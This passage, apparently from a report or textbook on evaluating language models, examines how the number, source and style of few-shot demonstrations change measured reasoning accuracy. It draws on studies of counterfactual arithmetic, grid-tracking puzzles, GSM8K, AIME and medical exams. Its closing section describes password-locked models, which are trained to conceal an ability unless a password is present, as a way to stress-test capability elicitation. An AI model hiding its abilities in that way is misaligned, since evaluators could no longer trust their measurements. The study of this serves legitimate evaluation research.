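An evaluator can measure the two abilities separately by having the same model solve each problem twice, once with its own breakdown and once with one written by a person. The gap between the scores estimates how much accuracy the model loses by having to find the steps. But the person's breakdown may also contain part of the solution, especially if the person can keep revising it until the model succeeds. It would be fairer to write the breakdowns before testing and use them on every problem, including those the model can already solve.

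## Unfamiliar arithmetic and graph tracking with up to thirty-two examples

Rewriting the demonstrations can fix a failure, but sometimes the prompt only needs more ordinary ones. Most of the reasoning tests so far used between one and eight demonstrations, and the LogiNumSynth series stopped at five. Experiments with 16, 32 or more show that results with two or three can be misleading.

### Addition in other bases

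*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) pairs eleven familiar tasks with altered versions that need the same kind of reasoning under a different rule. In one pair, the model judges chess openings on a normal board and on a board where knights and bishops have swapped places. A model with a general method should do about equally well on both versions, while one that relies on patterns common in its training data should do worse on the altered one.

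The arithmetic task was to add two-digit numbers in base 10 and in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries as soon as it reaches nine. For 27 + 35 in base 9, the right column is 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1. The left column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63, whereas in base 10 it would be 62.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 1,000 sums in each base. In bases other than 10, the base-10 answer was always wrong. To check that GPT-4 understood the notation, they also asked it which number comes after a given one. It was right 90% of the time in base 9, 91% in base 11 and 100% in base 16. The table shows the percentage of sums it got right, always with step-by-step reasoning.

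| Worked demonstrations | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

With 16 demonstrations, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 30.4 points in base 11 and 14.7 points in base 16. With two, it was below the zero-shot score in both bases, and in base 16 it was still below with four. An evaluator who stopped at two would have concluded that demonstrations harm GPT-4 in these bases. Wu and colleagues suggest that the early drop comes from the letters that both bases use as extra digits.

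### What a plateau can prove

With 16 demonstrations, GPT-4 was still 11 to 13 points less accurate in bases 9, 11 and 16 than in base 10, and the gains from adding demonstrations were getting smaller. Wu and colleagues infer that more demonstrations are unlikely to close the gap, at least for arithmetic. They take the gap as evidence that GPT-4's skill at addition is partly specific to base 10, though they accept that they can't rule out that a better prompt would close it.

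Shrinking gains are weak evidence of a plateau, because gains have to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. A more informative measure is the share of remaining errors that each doubling of the demonstrations removes. In base 11, going from four to eight demonstrations removed 35% of the errors, and going from eight to 16 removed 36%. If that rate continued, 64 demonstrations would leave about 5% of the answers wrong.

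Improvement in base 9 did slow, from removing 30% of the errors to removing 18%. But the last gain was 2.6 points, with a margin of about ±2 points if 10% of the answers changed. Even 1,000 questions are therefore too few to tell whether improvement had nearly stopped or continued at the earlier rate.

A real plateau would also apply only to demonstrations of the same kind. The printed base-11 example shows that 5 + 8 = 12 without explaining that thirteen is one eleven and two, so it leaves out the unfamiliar part of the method, much as the ordinary demonstrations of long addition did. In base 9, 20 pairs of digits have a sum that is written differently than in base 10, and each demonstration can show at most two of them. GPT-4 may have been learning these sums one by one. Demonstrations that explicitly convert each column's sum would test this, and far fewer of them might be enough.

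### Demonstrations chosen from the model's mistakes

That experiment used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on another kind of altered arithmetic, in which addition comes before multiplication. Under this rule, 3 + 2 × 4 = 5 × 4 = 20.

Fioravanti and colleagues built the demonstrations from each model's own mistakes. The model works through practice expressions one at a time. Whenever it gets one wrong, a program writes out the correct steps and adds them to the prompt for all later expressions. They drew the practice expressions either from the same difficulty level as the test or from the easiest level, and compared both methods with randomly chosen demonstrations.

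The table shows percentage accuracy for Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning version, Flash Thinking, averaged over three runs with 200 expressions per level. "Easy" means ten demonstrations chosen from mistakes on the easiest level.

| Test expressions | Flash, none | Flash, 10 random | Flash, 10 easy | Thinking, none | Thinking, 10 random | Thinking, 10 easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level of brackets | 63.5 | 90.5 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
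| Two levels, few operations | 35.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 74.3 | 80.5 | 87.0 |
| Two levels, more operations | 21.7 | 27.1 | 31.5 | 56.5 | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| Two levels, most operations | 13.3 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 46.5 | 67.5 | 76.5 |
| Three levels, few operations | 14.5 | 13.7 | 14.6 | 44.5 | 45.0 | 58.5 |

On problems with three levels of brackets, ten random demonstrations did not improve Flash Thinking's score, but ten easy ones raised it by 14 points. DeepSeek's reasoning model showed a similar difference in a single run, rising from 31.5% to 35.5% with random demonstrations and to 47.0% with easy ones. An evaluator who varied only the number of random demonstrations could have missed this gain.

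Choosing examples from mistakes mattered less than choosing easy ones. When the examples came from mistakes at the test's own level, Flash Thinking scored 46.5% on three levels of brackets, about the same as with random examples. Short expressions may show the changed rule more clearly because they have fewer other steps around it. But in the bar-sorting puzzles that BDH-CQ solved, the examples had to be as long as the question, perhaps because they also showed how large the answer should be, whereas every answer here is a single number.

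None of the demonstrations improved ordinary Flash's score on problems with three levels of brackets. Flash Thinking scored three times as high on these problems without any demonstrations, so ordinary Flash may have been held back mainly by the lack of long reasoning rather than by a reasoning limit.

The layout of the steps also mattered. The Gemini results above come from demonstrations with each step on its own line. When the steps were in a bracketed list, demonstrations either barely changed Flash Thinking's accuracy or lowered it. DeepSeek's reasoning model made its gains with the bracketed list, so the better layout may differ between models.

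Fioravanti and colleagues report that accuracy generally levelled off at about ten demonstrations and usually fell beyond 50, perhaps because the prompt became so long. They chart only part of the evidence for this, and with 200 questions per level, they could have missed further gains of a few points. GPT-4 gained 7.3 points in base 11 between eight and 16 demonstrations, so ten is not a general threshold.

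### Finding a grid behind a list of fruit

In a graph-tracking puzzle, the model has to work out a hidden map from a list of words. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, print an example that comes from this grid:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prune | pear | apple | berry |
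| lime | tomato | cucumber | date |
| banana | grape | mango | avocado |
| pineapple | raspberry | strawberry | olive |

The prompt gives the model a random walk of 48 to 80 steps between neighboring squares, but not the grid itself. One walk begins with avocado, mango, strawberry and raspberry. Six pairs follow, such as lime and cucumber or pear and berry. In each pair, the second fruit is two squares to the right of the first. The model must then complete the pair that starts with prune, and the correct answer is apple.

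The task comes from *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026). The open models they tested scored about 40% at best on grids of this size. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when the hidden map was a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids, even with reasoning switched on. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost perfectly, so the two-step rule was not the problem. Lepori and colleagues concluded that even the best models can't reliably use new patterns they find in a prompt.

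They had also tried putting solved puzzles before the question for the open models, without success. According to Matsutani and colleagues, that prompt contained at most three solved puzzles, all with the same words in the same places. A model could copy from them or rule out answers without having to work out a new map.

Matsutani and colleagues used up to 32 solved puzzles and gave each one a new arrangement of fruit. One demonstration is therefore a complete puzzle, with its own walk, pairs and answer. They tested five shapes:

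- square grids of 4 × 4, 5 × 5 and 3 × 5
- a 4 × 4 triangular grid
- a 4 × 4 torus, where a walk that leaves one side comes back on the opposite side

Three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters improved on every shape, and the gains tapered off as the number of demonstrations grew. Demonstrations also helped when their shapes differed from the question's.

Three commercial models received 0, 2, 8 or 32 demonstrations, with 300 test puzzles for each shape. They had to answer with a single fruit in at most 16 tokens, which left no room to write out their reasoning. All three benefited from the demonstrations, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra, with reasoning switched off, scored above 80% with 32 of them.

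### Guessing by elimination

The puzzle has a shortcut that doesn't require tracking the map. In the 4 × 4 example, the six pairs and the question use 13 of the 16 fruits. Only apple, raspberry and olive are left, and the answer is always one of these three. A model that learns from the demonstrations to pick an unused fruit will score about 33%, compared with 6% for guessing among all 16. The 40% that Lepori and colleagues found for open models is not much better than 33%.

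In one of two checks for the shortcut, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the question, which destroys the information about neighbors but still allows elimination. The Qwen3 models did almost as well, so most of their improvement probably came from elimination. The commercial models did clearly worse, so they must have been using the map.

The other check included only answers that were among the three remaining fruits. With demonstrations, more than a third of these were correct. The improvement was small for Llama-3.2-3B but large for the commercial models. GPT-6.1-Terra's 80% is also far higher than elimination could produce on a 4 × 4 grid.

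The demonstrations seem to have helped models use a map they were already forming. Matsutani and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the Qwen3 models' internal activity which fruits were neighbors. It worked about equally well with any number of demonstrations, including none. Erasing this information hurt the models' answers more when the prompt contained demonstrations, which suggests that the models were relying on it more.

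A test that stopped at three solved puzzles with one repeated map would have supported the claim that models can't use the hidden grid. The two studies used different models, and their demonstrations differed in number and content, so comparing them does not show which change mattered most. But GPT-6.1-Terra improved on the same questions when given more demonstrations, which shows that its failures without them were not a reasoning limit.

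### From dozens to hundreds

Early few-shot prompts were short partly because models could process little text. GPT-3 could take only 2,048 tokens, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 could take up to 128,000, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues used longer context windows to include up to hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, an approach known as many-shot prompting, and found substantial improvements over few-shot prompts on various tasks.

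Worked demonstrations have less predictable effects. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 128 of them on mathematics problems and questions about detective stories. As demonstrations were added, accuracy was unstable and often fell for models not trained to reason at length, including Llama 3.3 70B, but rose for reasoning models. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B improved from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, while its chains of thought became 24% shorter. With thinking switched off, the model scored 65.8% with the same 128 demonstrations.

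Those figures start at 16 demonstrations, so they don't show whether 128 are better than none. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), worked demonstrations made five smaller reasoning models less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the drop was 1 to 5% with one demonstration and 4 to 8% with three. A similar drop in base-16 arithmetic reversed with more demonstrations, so these results don't show what 100 demonstrations would do.

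Chung and colleagues shuffled each set of demonstrations five times and found that order affected scores on reasoning tasks more as the sets grew. On one mathematics task with 64 demonstrations, a better order raised the score by up to 5.4 points.

Long prompts also require more compute. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces this by up to a factor of ten by storing the model's processing of one large set of examples for reuse and adding a few examples similar to each question. This method may work less well for reasoning. Chung and colleagues found that choosing demonstrations whose questions resembled the one being asked did not help on their reasoning tasks, probably because similar-looking problems can need different methods.

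### When to vary the number

An evaluator needs to test several different numbers of demonstrations before claiming that they don't help or that they hurt performance. This matters most when the task has an unfamiliar rule or a hidden structure and the model already gets some answers right.

Doubling the number of demonstrations each time covers a wide range with few tests. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests models that take images as well as text, using 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. It keeps the instructions the same and uses ten different sets of demonstrations for each number and task. Where possible, each answer appears equally often in a set, so a model can't gain just by learning which answer is common. Averaging over the ten sets reduces the uncertainty from the choice of demonstrations.

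With 300 questions, this design requires 18,300 answers for each task. The evaluator can start with a zero-shot run and one set each of 1, 4 and 32 demonstrations, which takes only 1,200 answers. The single demonstration is included because accuracy can peak there, as it did in the small transformers that Yin and Wang trained. The evaluator can then use the rest of the answer budget where the scores differ.

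The full series is unnecessary for a model that already answers nearly every question correctly. It also shows little if every final answer is wrong, unless the evaluator can give partial credit. Matsutani and colleagues counted correct cells in the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI because their models rarely got a whole grid right, and these scores rose with more demonstrations. Partial credit needs its own baseline, however, since copying the input grid gets 51% of the cells right on the first version of ARC-AGI and 57% on the second.

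More examples are also unlikely to help if they all leave out the hard step. Thirty-two finished Hamilton paths don't show how to backtrack from a dead end, so the evaluator should rewrite one demonstration to include that step before adding more.

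## Competition mathematics and models trained to reason

In 2022, worked demonstrations improved GSM8K scores largely by getting models to write out steps, which newer models do without demonstrations. Developers first fine-tuned chat models on large numbers of step-by-step solutions. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Such reasoning models write long chains of thought that include false starts, checks and corrections.

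A shot gain of zero may only mean that such a model already writes solutions at least as good as the demonstrations. A negative gain may mean that the demonstrations lead the model to copy a shorter or less suitable way of working. Neither result is much evidence about the hardest problem the model can solve.

### A scorer that missed zero-shot answers

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with and without demonstrations on the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 problems) and MATH (5,000 problems from high-school competitions). They used open-weight chat models, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In every prompt, they asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command.

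With the usual scoring software, eight demonstrations improved accuracy on GSM8K. But the software took the last number in a reply as the answer, whether or not it was boxed. In one zero-shot reply, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the software recorded 12. With demonstrations, the models tended to finish with the answer, so the software made this mistake less often. When Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the boxed answer, zero-shot accuracy rose above every few-shot score.

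That first comparison was instead unfair to few-shot prompting, since they had corrected only the zero-shot scores. They then used the corrected scorer for all prompts and tried seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations, such as taking the problems most similar to the question. In most cases, the few-shot prompts did no better than the zero-shot prompt. Varying the number of demonstrations produced a few gains of about 0.2 points (three problems) on GSM8K. On MATH, nearly every few-shot version did worse.

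Demonstrations did clearly improve the scores of Llama-3.2-1B and two older models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, even with the corrected scorer. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them. These results fit the 2022 findings, since demonstrations still help models that don't yet write good solutions unaided.

### Better demonstrations and scrambled ones

The standard demonstrations may have been too easy. To test this, Cheng and colleagues replaced them with solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A typical R1 solution, to a puzzle about a 360-piece jigsaw, includes a calculation of the two people's rates, a second reading of the question, and then the division. The new demonstrations generally did better than the standard ones. They also beat the zero-shot prompt in a few set-ups, such as Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max,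 but the gains were small.

Cheng and colleagues then corrupted the demonstrations by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most cases accuracy hardly fell, especially for the 72-billion-parameter model. They conclude that strong models largely ignore the demonstrations and follow the instruction. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B gave little attention weight to the demonstrations while generating its answers.

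The damage test shows that the models didn't need the demonstrations' content, but it can't show that they didn't use it, because even intact demonstrations gave almost no benefit to remove. Attention weights are also hard to interpret, since information from a demonstration can reach the answer indirectly, through the model's processing of the question.

The errors suggest that the demonstrations had some effect. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong with no demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight, but it missed only 91 problems both times, and 183 answers changed between right and wrong. Cheng and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, so random sampling did not cause the changes. However, even a trivial change to a prompt can change a model's solution, so the changes don't show that the model learned anything from the examples.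 With this many changed answers, the 95% margin on the gain is about ±2 points, so a small real effect in either direction is possible.

### Mathstral's nine-point loss

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were mostly redundant. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found a clear loss on GSM8K with Mathstral-7B, a model that Mistral tuned for multi-step mathematics. They also tested two general chat models of similar size.

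The few-shot tests used 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 random demonstrations from the GSM8K training set, with or without an instruction about the answer format, and two ways of extracting the answers. The result for each of these 20 combinations is an average over ten runs. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the few-shot rows show only the best combination for each model.

| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
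|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Demonstrations from the dataset | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own solutions as demonstrations | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| Its own solutions, written after the added sentence | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral scored 83.8% when given the problem alone and at most 74.2% with demonstrations from the dataset. Mistral had reported 77.1%, which Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce. An evaluator who used only the standard few-shot prompt would not have known that a simpler prompt would let Mathstral solve more than a third of the problems it got wrong.

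For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain from demonstrations depended heavily on which zero-shot prompt was used for comparison. Its best score with dataset demonstrations was 13 points higher than with the problem alone, but about a point lower than with the added sentence. One problem was to find how much water is in a mixture of two drinks after some of one has spilled. Llama started with a wrong answer, 16 liters, and followed it with a justification, even though it reached the correct figure of 15 along the way. Mathstral worked through numbered steps and gave its answer at the end. Either a demonstration or the added sentence could get Llama to put the steps first too.

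The source of the demonstrations mattered too. When Mathstral's demonstrations were its own correct solutions to other problems, it scored up to 83.6%, almost the same as without demonstrations. The loss therefore came mostly from the dataset's human-written solutions rather than from having examples in the prompt. For Llama, 16 of its own solutions, written after the added sentence, raised accuracy to 84.4%, three points above the best zero-shot score, so demonstrations in a suitable style can still help some chat models.

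### A learning curve made of formatting

The two methods of extracting answers gave very different results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first looks for a number after four hash signs, the format used in the dataset's own solutions. The second prompts the model to restate its final answer as a single number. Both methods were applied to the same set of the model's solutions. The table gives the results, in percent, for prompts without the format instruction.

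| Demonstrations | Accuracy, hash signs | Answers the hash rule couldn't read | Accuracy, restated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 96.5 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 16.1 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 4.6 | 84.5 |

The model seems to learn grade-school mathematics from 16 examples by the first measure, but by the second it could already do the mathematics and the examples taught it to write hash signs. Accuracy with restated answers even fell slightly between one demonstration and sixteen. Reporting the share of unreadable answers at each number of demonstrations would reveal this formatting effect.

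Adding the format instruction nearly eliminated the unreadable answers, but it lowered Qwen's best score with dataset demonstrations from 87.6% to 84.0%. Mathstral's best score rose by about a point, so an instruction may distract one model without harming another.

### One demonstration on thirty AIME problems

The clearest result in favor of demonstrations comes from Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The hardest test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American invitational competition for high-school students. The table shows how many problems the models solved.

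| Demonstrations | R1-1.5B | R1-7B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 17 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 13 |

One demonstration was best for three of the models and tied for best for the fourth. Ge and colleagues conclude that demonstrations still help reasoning models and that one is the best number.

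On 30 problems, R1-32B's rise from 3 solved to 17 would be statistically significant whichever problems changed (p ≤ 0.003 by McNemar's exact test), and so would R1-14B's rise from 2 to 11. The advantage of one demonstration over five is much less certain. R1-32B solved 17 problems with one and 13 with five, and even if it had lost four problems and gained none, p would be 0.125. The agreement between models adds some support, but they were all tested on the same 30 problems.

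The larger difficulty is the zero-shot baseline. The prompt was just the word "Question", the problem, and the word "Answer". DeepSeek had trained these models as chat models, which are meant to be prompted with special markers around the user's message. Ge and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which can get a model stuck in a loop. Without demonstrations, R1-32B used phrases such as "wait" or "let me verify" an average of 414 times per AIME problem, and R1-1.5B used them 838 times. The models are unlikely to have made hundreds of separate attempts to check their work on each problem. On MATH, many chains of thought had the opposite problem and were shorter than 30 tokens.

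Results from a fifth model make the baseline look even less reliable. R1-8B, which DeepSeek built on Llama, solved 11 of the 30 problems with no demonstrations, nearly four times as many as the much larger R1-32B. Its different base model could explain some of that lead, but its prompt also used the words "User" and "Assistant", which look more like a conversation. With five demonstrations, R1-8B solved only seven problems, though the drop could be chance. There is no sign that demonstrations helped the one model whose zero-shot prompt seems to have worked.

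The experiment shows that one worked example can make up for a prompt that doesn't suit a reasoning model. To show that the example improves reasoning, Ge and colleagues would have needed to compare it with a zero-shot prompt in the model's own chat format, using ordinary random sampling and several attempts at each problem.

### Losses on medical exams and absurd soccer

An earlier result had raised doubts about demonstrations for reasoning models. In 2023, Microsoft researchers developed Medprompt, which gave GPT-4 worked examples similar to each question and combined the answers from several runs. It brought GPT-4 Turbo to 90.2% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical licensing questions. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) then found in *From Medprompt to o1* that o1-preview scored 96.0% with a plain zero-shot prompt.

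Five demonstrations lowered o1-preview's accuracy on MedQA by more than the variation between three runs. On the other medical tests, the effect of demonstrations was mixed and on average negative. Asking the model to take its time improved its scores, as did a majority vote over several runs. Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model, but its chain of thought was hidden, so they could not check what had gone wrong. There was also little room for a gain, since o1-preview was wrong on only about one question in 25 without demonstrations.

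Demonstrations also lowered scores on a much easier task. For *Absurd World* (2026), Albright, Muktadir and colleagues gave 14 models the commentary on a soccer shootout and asked who had won. Each side takes five shots, so the model only has to count. Each model got 100 prompts under each of seven sets of rules, some of them unusual, such as a point for every miss or victory for the lower score.

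Average accuracy fell from 94.6% with no demonstrations to 81.8% with three. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model, scored 100% under every set of rules without demonstrations, but between 88% and 98% with them. Albright and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the models were unfamiliar with this kind of prompt.

Some of the average loss comes from the choice of questions, because the few-shot questions, unlike the zero-shot ones, came from the half that models had answered worst. But this could at most double the error rate, from 5.4% to 10.8%, and the rate with demonstrations was 18.2%. It also can't explain DeepSeek-R1's losses, because that model had made no mistakes on either half.

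The unusual rules don't seem to be the main cause either, since accuracy fell by 11.8 points under the ordinary rules and by about 13 under the others. Another possible cause is a conflict within the prompt. Each question asked the model to work out its reasoning, and if the demonstrations showed only final answers, they would have encouraged it to skip that step. However, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 78% to 98% when the lower score won, so the examples may have helped it apply a rule it had been getting wrong.

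### Shorter reasoning, borrowed style and distraction

These results suggest that a correct demonstration can lower accuracy in three ways. The model may copy the demonstration's length, copy its style, or lose track of the question among the extra material.

There is good evidence that demonstrations shorten reasoning. Ge and colleagues found that the R1 models' correct solutions on MATH clustered around 100 thinking tokens when the prompt contained five short worked examples. They also describe an AIME problem that R1-32B solved both with and without demonstrations. Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest member is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the members of A.

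For each number a in A, there are 2ᵃ⁻¹ sets with a as their largest member, because each smaller number can be included or left out. Writing 2,024 as a sum of powers of two gives 1,024 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. The members of A are therefore 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, which add up to 55.

Without demonstrations, R1-32B reached 55, switched between 55 and 2,024 several times, and settled on 55 after 1,088 tokens. With demonstrations, it reached the same answer in 420 tokens. The extra checks were unnecessary here, but on a problem where the first attempt is wrong, a shorter solution could leave out the check that would have caught the error. GPT-5.4's accuracy on long line puzzles improved with reasoning effort, which shows how much accuracy can depend on the amount of reasoning a model does.

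*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team at Yandex, 2026) describes a base model, one that has not yet had the fine-tuning that produces a chat assistant. On MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, longer worked demonstrations generally raised the scores of several base models. On harder problems, the team found that demonstrations can limit how long a model reasons, so it switched to zero-shot prompts and let the model choose the length.

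The team did not publish a direct comparison on the hardest mathematics, but it tested three base models both ways on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt.

| Base model | One worked demonstration | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |

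The three models score about the same with one demonstration but differ by up to 26 points without it. The first column used greedy decoding and the second used random sampling, so the demonstration may not account for all of the change. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 38.1% with one demonstration but close to zero on the team's zero-shot reasoning tests. Some base models, then, still need a demonstration to attempt the problem properly.

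The dataset's solutions lowered Mathstral's score by more than nine points when used as demonstrations, while its own solutions did no harm. Style explains this better than distraction by the extra problems, which should have done similar damage with either set of solutions. Pushkin and colleagues describe the effect of demonstrations as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Demonstrations guide a model towards writing steps, but they also require it to adapt to a style, follow a format and keep the examples separate from the question. For a model that no longer needs the guidance, they only add these demands.

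An evaluator can often tell these explanations apart with two more measurements. The first is reply length with and without demonstrations. If replies to the hard problems become much shorter with demonstrations and accuracy falls, the obvious next test is to use longer demonstrations or none. The second is accuracy with the model's own correct solutions as demonstrations. If the loss disappears, the style of the original demonstrations probably caused it.

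### Solving a problem at least once in k attempts

With zero-shot prompts, base models' replies vary widely and often contain formatting errors. The Alice AI Team therefore let the models attempt each hard problem many times and reported pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

If a model has probability p of solving a certain problem on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is

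pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The benchmark score is the average over all problems. In practice, p is unknown, so an evaluator can make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The fraction of all groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer is C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives the estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

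For example, if 2 of 32 attempts are correct, the estimated pass@8 is 1 − (24 × 23) / (32 × 31), or about 44%.

The measure helps most when single-attempt accuracy is close to zero. The table shows, in percent, how it separates problems a model rarely solves from those it never solves.

| Single attempt | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 33.7 | 80.6 |
| 20 | 83.2 | 99.9 |

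A prompt that raises p, the success rate per attempt, from 1% to 5% on every problem would add only 4 points to ordinary accuracy but 53 points to pass@32. Pass@k is therefore a useful remedy for a floor effect. It can also show that a model sometimes solves a problem that it fails on most attempts, in which case the failure is one of reliability.

Demonstrations can affect single-attempt accuracy and pass@32 differently. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of two problems, so its single-attempt accuracy is 20% and its pass@32 is 99.9%. A demonstration of a method that suits only the first problem raises the model's chance of solving that problem to 60% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. Single-attempt accuracy rises to 30%, but pass@32 falls to 50%. An evaluator who looked only at single-attempt accuracy would wrongly conclude that the demonstration had raised the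 limit of what the model can do.

Pass@k rewards lucky guesses, so it suits AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, much better than yes-or-no questions, where random guessing gives a pass@8 of 99.6%. It also assumes that someone can recognize the correct attempt. A user without an answer key has to choose among the attempts, for example by majority vote. Majority voting raised o1-preview's scores on all the medical tests, but it can't pick out a correct answer that appears only once in 32 attempts.

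With 32 attempts per problem and no demonstrations, the base models of AliceAI and Qwen3.5-35B each solved 96.7% of the problems on AIME 2026. Both use only about 3 billion parameters for each token. On IMO-AnswerBench, a harder set of olympiad problems, their pass@8 scores were 88.7% and 84.5%, respectively. These figures aren't directly comparable with R1-32B's 17 out of 30 on AIME 2024, which came from single attempts, but the 2025 scores are not a reliable guide to what models of this size can now do.

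### What developers advise and use

DeepSeek's researchers warned in their 2025 report on R1 that few-shot prompts might impair the model, and this concern led Ge and colleagues to run their experiments. DeepSeek also leaves demonstrations out of its benchmark tests, according to the blog post *Prompting Reasoning Models Differently* (tianpan.co, 2026).

OpenAI's help center generally advises starting with a zero-shot prompt, then trying a few examples, and fine-tuning only if neither works. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to models such as o3 and o4-mini, explains that reasoning models need different prompts from its GPT models. For reasoning models, too, OpenAI has recommended trying a prompt without examples first. If the output has to meet more complex requirements, a few examples may help, provided they match the instructions closely.

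Anthropic is more favorable to examples. Its *Prompting best practices* describes them as one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of Claude's output, and Anthropic has recommended using three to five. For Claude's long reasoning mode, Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* says examples work well and Claude will reason along similar lines, but it may do better if left to think in its own way.

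This advice is for people who want useful output and will often accept a small loss of accuracy to get a consistent format. Evaluators who want to know how far a model can reason use different prompts for different models and tasks. The official reports for Mathstral and Qwen2.5 used few-shot prompts with worked solutions. The Alice AI Team uses five demonstrations for most tests of knowledge, one for standard programming tests, and none for the hardest mathematics. The prompt alone can therefore change a model's published score on a benchmark by several points, which probably explains why Mathstral has scores of both 77.1% and 83.8% on GSM8K.

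## Models whose hidden ability is known in advance

In most of the experiments so far, nobody knew whether the model had the ability being tested. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by hiding an ability in a model and then testing which methods recover it.

### Locking an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, usually an ordinary-looking sentence placed before and after the problem. The models learned to imitate a strong model of about 7 billion parameters when the password was present, and a weaker model when it was missing or wrong. On most tasks, the weaker model had about a billion parameters.

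The main tasks were writing programs, solving MATH problems, explaining the mistake in a program, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. After locking each model, Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover its ability without the password. They could then compare the result with the model's score when given the password.

They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For instance, a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary does not test whether a model can translate French words.

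The experiment measures how often a method misses an ability that is there, which determines how much its failures mean. Let q be the probability, before any test, that a model has the ability, and r the share of hidden abilities that the method recovers. If the method never succeeds when the ability is absent, the probability that the model has the ability despite a failed test is

q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + 1 − q]

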